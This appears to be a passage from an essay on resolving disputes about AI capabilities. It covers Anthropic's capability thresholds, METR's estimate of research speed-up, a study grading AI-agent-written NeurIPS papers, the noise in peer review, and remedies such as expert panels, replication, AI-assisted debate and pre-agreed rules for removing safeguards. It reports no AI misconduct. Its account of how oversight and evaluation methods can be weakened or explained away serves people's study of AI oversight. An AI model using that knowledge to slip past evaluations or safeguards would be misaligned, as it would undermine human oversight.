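The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. thezvi objects more strongly to the company's November decision on AI research. In June Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained twofold speed-up as a reason for thinking that the AI research threshold had not been crossed. Just before the November decision, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, which doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

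Anthropic acted before resolving its doubts about CB-2. It released Fable 5, the general version of the same model, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, and offered the unrestricted version only to vetted users. When a precaution is reasonable whichever side is right, adopting it is usually quicker than settling the argument.

### How far expert graders agree

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

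The reviewers rejected both agent-written papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

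There are reasons to be cautious about these grades. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that their doubts could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They published the reviews so that others could check them.

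The verdict is probably right in this case. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and AI reviewers with no approach of their own to defend made many of the same criticisms. The researchers disagree more about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or got stuck on their first ideas.

Closer cases are much harder to judge. NeurIPS tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, about half the variation in scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

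Suppose two committees each accept 50 of the same 200 papers, and 25 papers are accepted by both. Each committee has accepted 25 papers that the other rejected, so they disagree about 50 papers, or a quarter of the total. If they had chosen at random, they would have 12 or 13 accepted papers in common, on average. The committees agree more often than that, but a paper accepted by one still has only a 50% chance of being accepted by the other. Rejections are more consistent, since each committee rejects 150 papers and 125 of those are rejected by both.

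This makes an acceptance weak evidence that an AI system does good research. As with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, readers also need to know how many attempts failed. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of being accepted, a developer who submits ten such papers has about a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

### Panels, replication and AI-assisted debate

A structured panel can remove some of the noise. The graders score the work separately, using the same written criteria, before discussing it. Suppose half the variation in one grader's scores reflects quality and half reflects personal taste. With four independent graders, taste accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the average scores. If a careful review takes 40 hours, Flyspeck's 40,000 hours would be enough for 1,000 reviews, or four for each of 250 papers.

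Averaging grades does not remove a bias that all the graders share, such as a dislike of AI-written work, but hiding who wrote each paper would help. In the laboratory trial, two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups so that the assessors could not tell which group each came from. A panel could likewise grade a mix of AI-written and human-written papers without being told which were which, although the writing style might reveal the origin of some.

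Replication shows whether a result depends on one model or one set-up. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found many of the same failures. This makes it less likely that the original software caused them. The same team chose the question and interpreted the results both times, so a replication by an outside group would have provided stronger evidence.

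In AI-assisted debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides between them. Kirgis and colleagues studied AI reviewers, not debate. The reviewers found many of the faults that human experts considered most serious, so AI critics in a debate could probably save the judge time. But they listed the serious faults beside many minor ones, and usually returned a "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts firmly rejected. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

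A debate could help with this problem by forcing each side to answer the other's strongest point, but the judge would still need enough expertise to recognize that point. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognize good research or would reject almost anything. A fair test would include papers of known and varied quality.

### Comparing these remedies with a formal proof

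| Remedy | Main cost | When the answer goes out of date | How the losing side can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | From a few hundred dollars to 20 work years | The theorem lasts, but the code needs updating | Reject the formal statement or an axiom, or find a fault in the checkers |
| Randomized trial | About 12 work years of participants' time in the biology trial, plus staff and laboratory | When people switch to better models | Blame chance, or say that other people or tasks would differ |
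| Scoring rule fixed in advance | Little for the rule, and one to two weeks or more per evaluation | When models outgrow the tasks or find new loopholes | Say that the rule measures the wrong thing |
| Expert panel | Days of each grader's time per paper | When a better model appears, if the dispute is about what AI can do | Challenge the graders or their standards |
| AI-assisted debate | Model use and the judge's time | The same as for a panel | Say that the judge followed the better debater |

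Formalization's advantage over panels and trials is now less in cost than in how long the answer lasts. A panel can be cheaper than a formal proof, and a large trial can cost more than Flyspeck did. The Kepler conjecture will still be true after people stop using HOL Light, but Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to repeat their study with newer models when they published it.

A formal proof is also harder to reject, because anyone who doubts it can run a checker on their own computer, while few people can repeat an eight-week laboratory trial. Outsiders may not be free to publish what they find. METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

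People can reject a trial's result or a panel's verdict, but agreements made in advance make either harder to explain away. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before participants began work and their statistical plan before they learned who had used AI. Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions from 12 collaborators before sharing any results, so nobody could claim afterwards to have expected exactly what happened. The median prediction gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a "Weak Accept". Most of the collaborators also expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but the agents did not.

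For a trial, the two sides should also agree on what they will do if the result is unclear. Suppose a developer wants to remove a safeguard from a model, and everyone agrees that doubling novices' success would be dangerous. Under one possible rule, the developer keeps the safeguard unless the whole interval is below 2. Under another, the developer removes it unless the whole interval is above 1. With the biology trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62, the developer would keep the safeguard under the first rule and remove it under the second. The choice of rule depends on whether it is worse to restrict a harmless model or to release a dangerous one, and the two sides are more likely to agree on a rule before they know whom the result favours.
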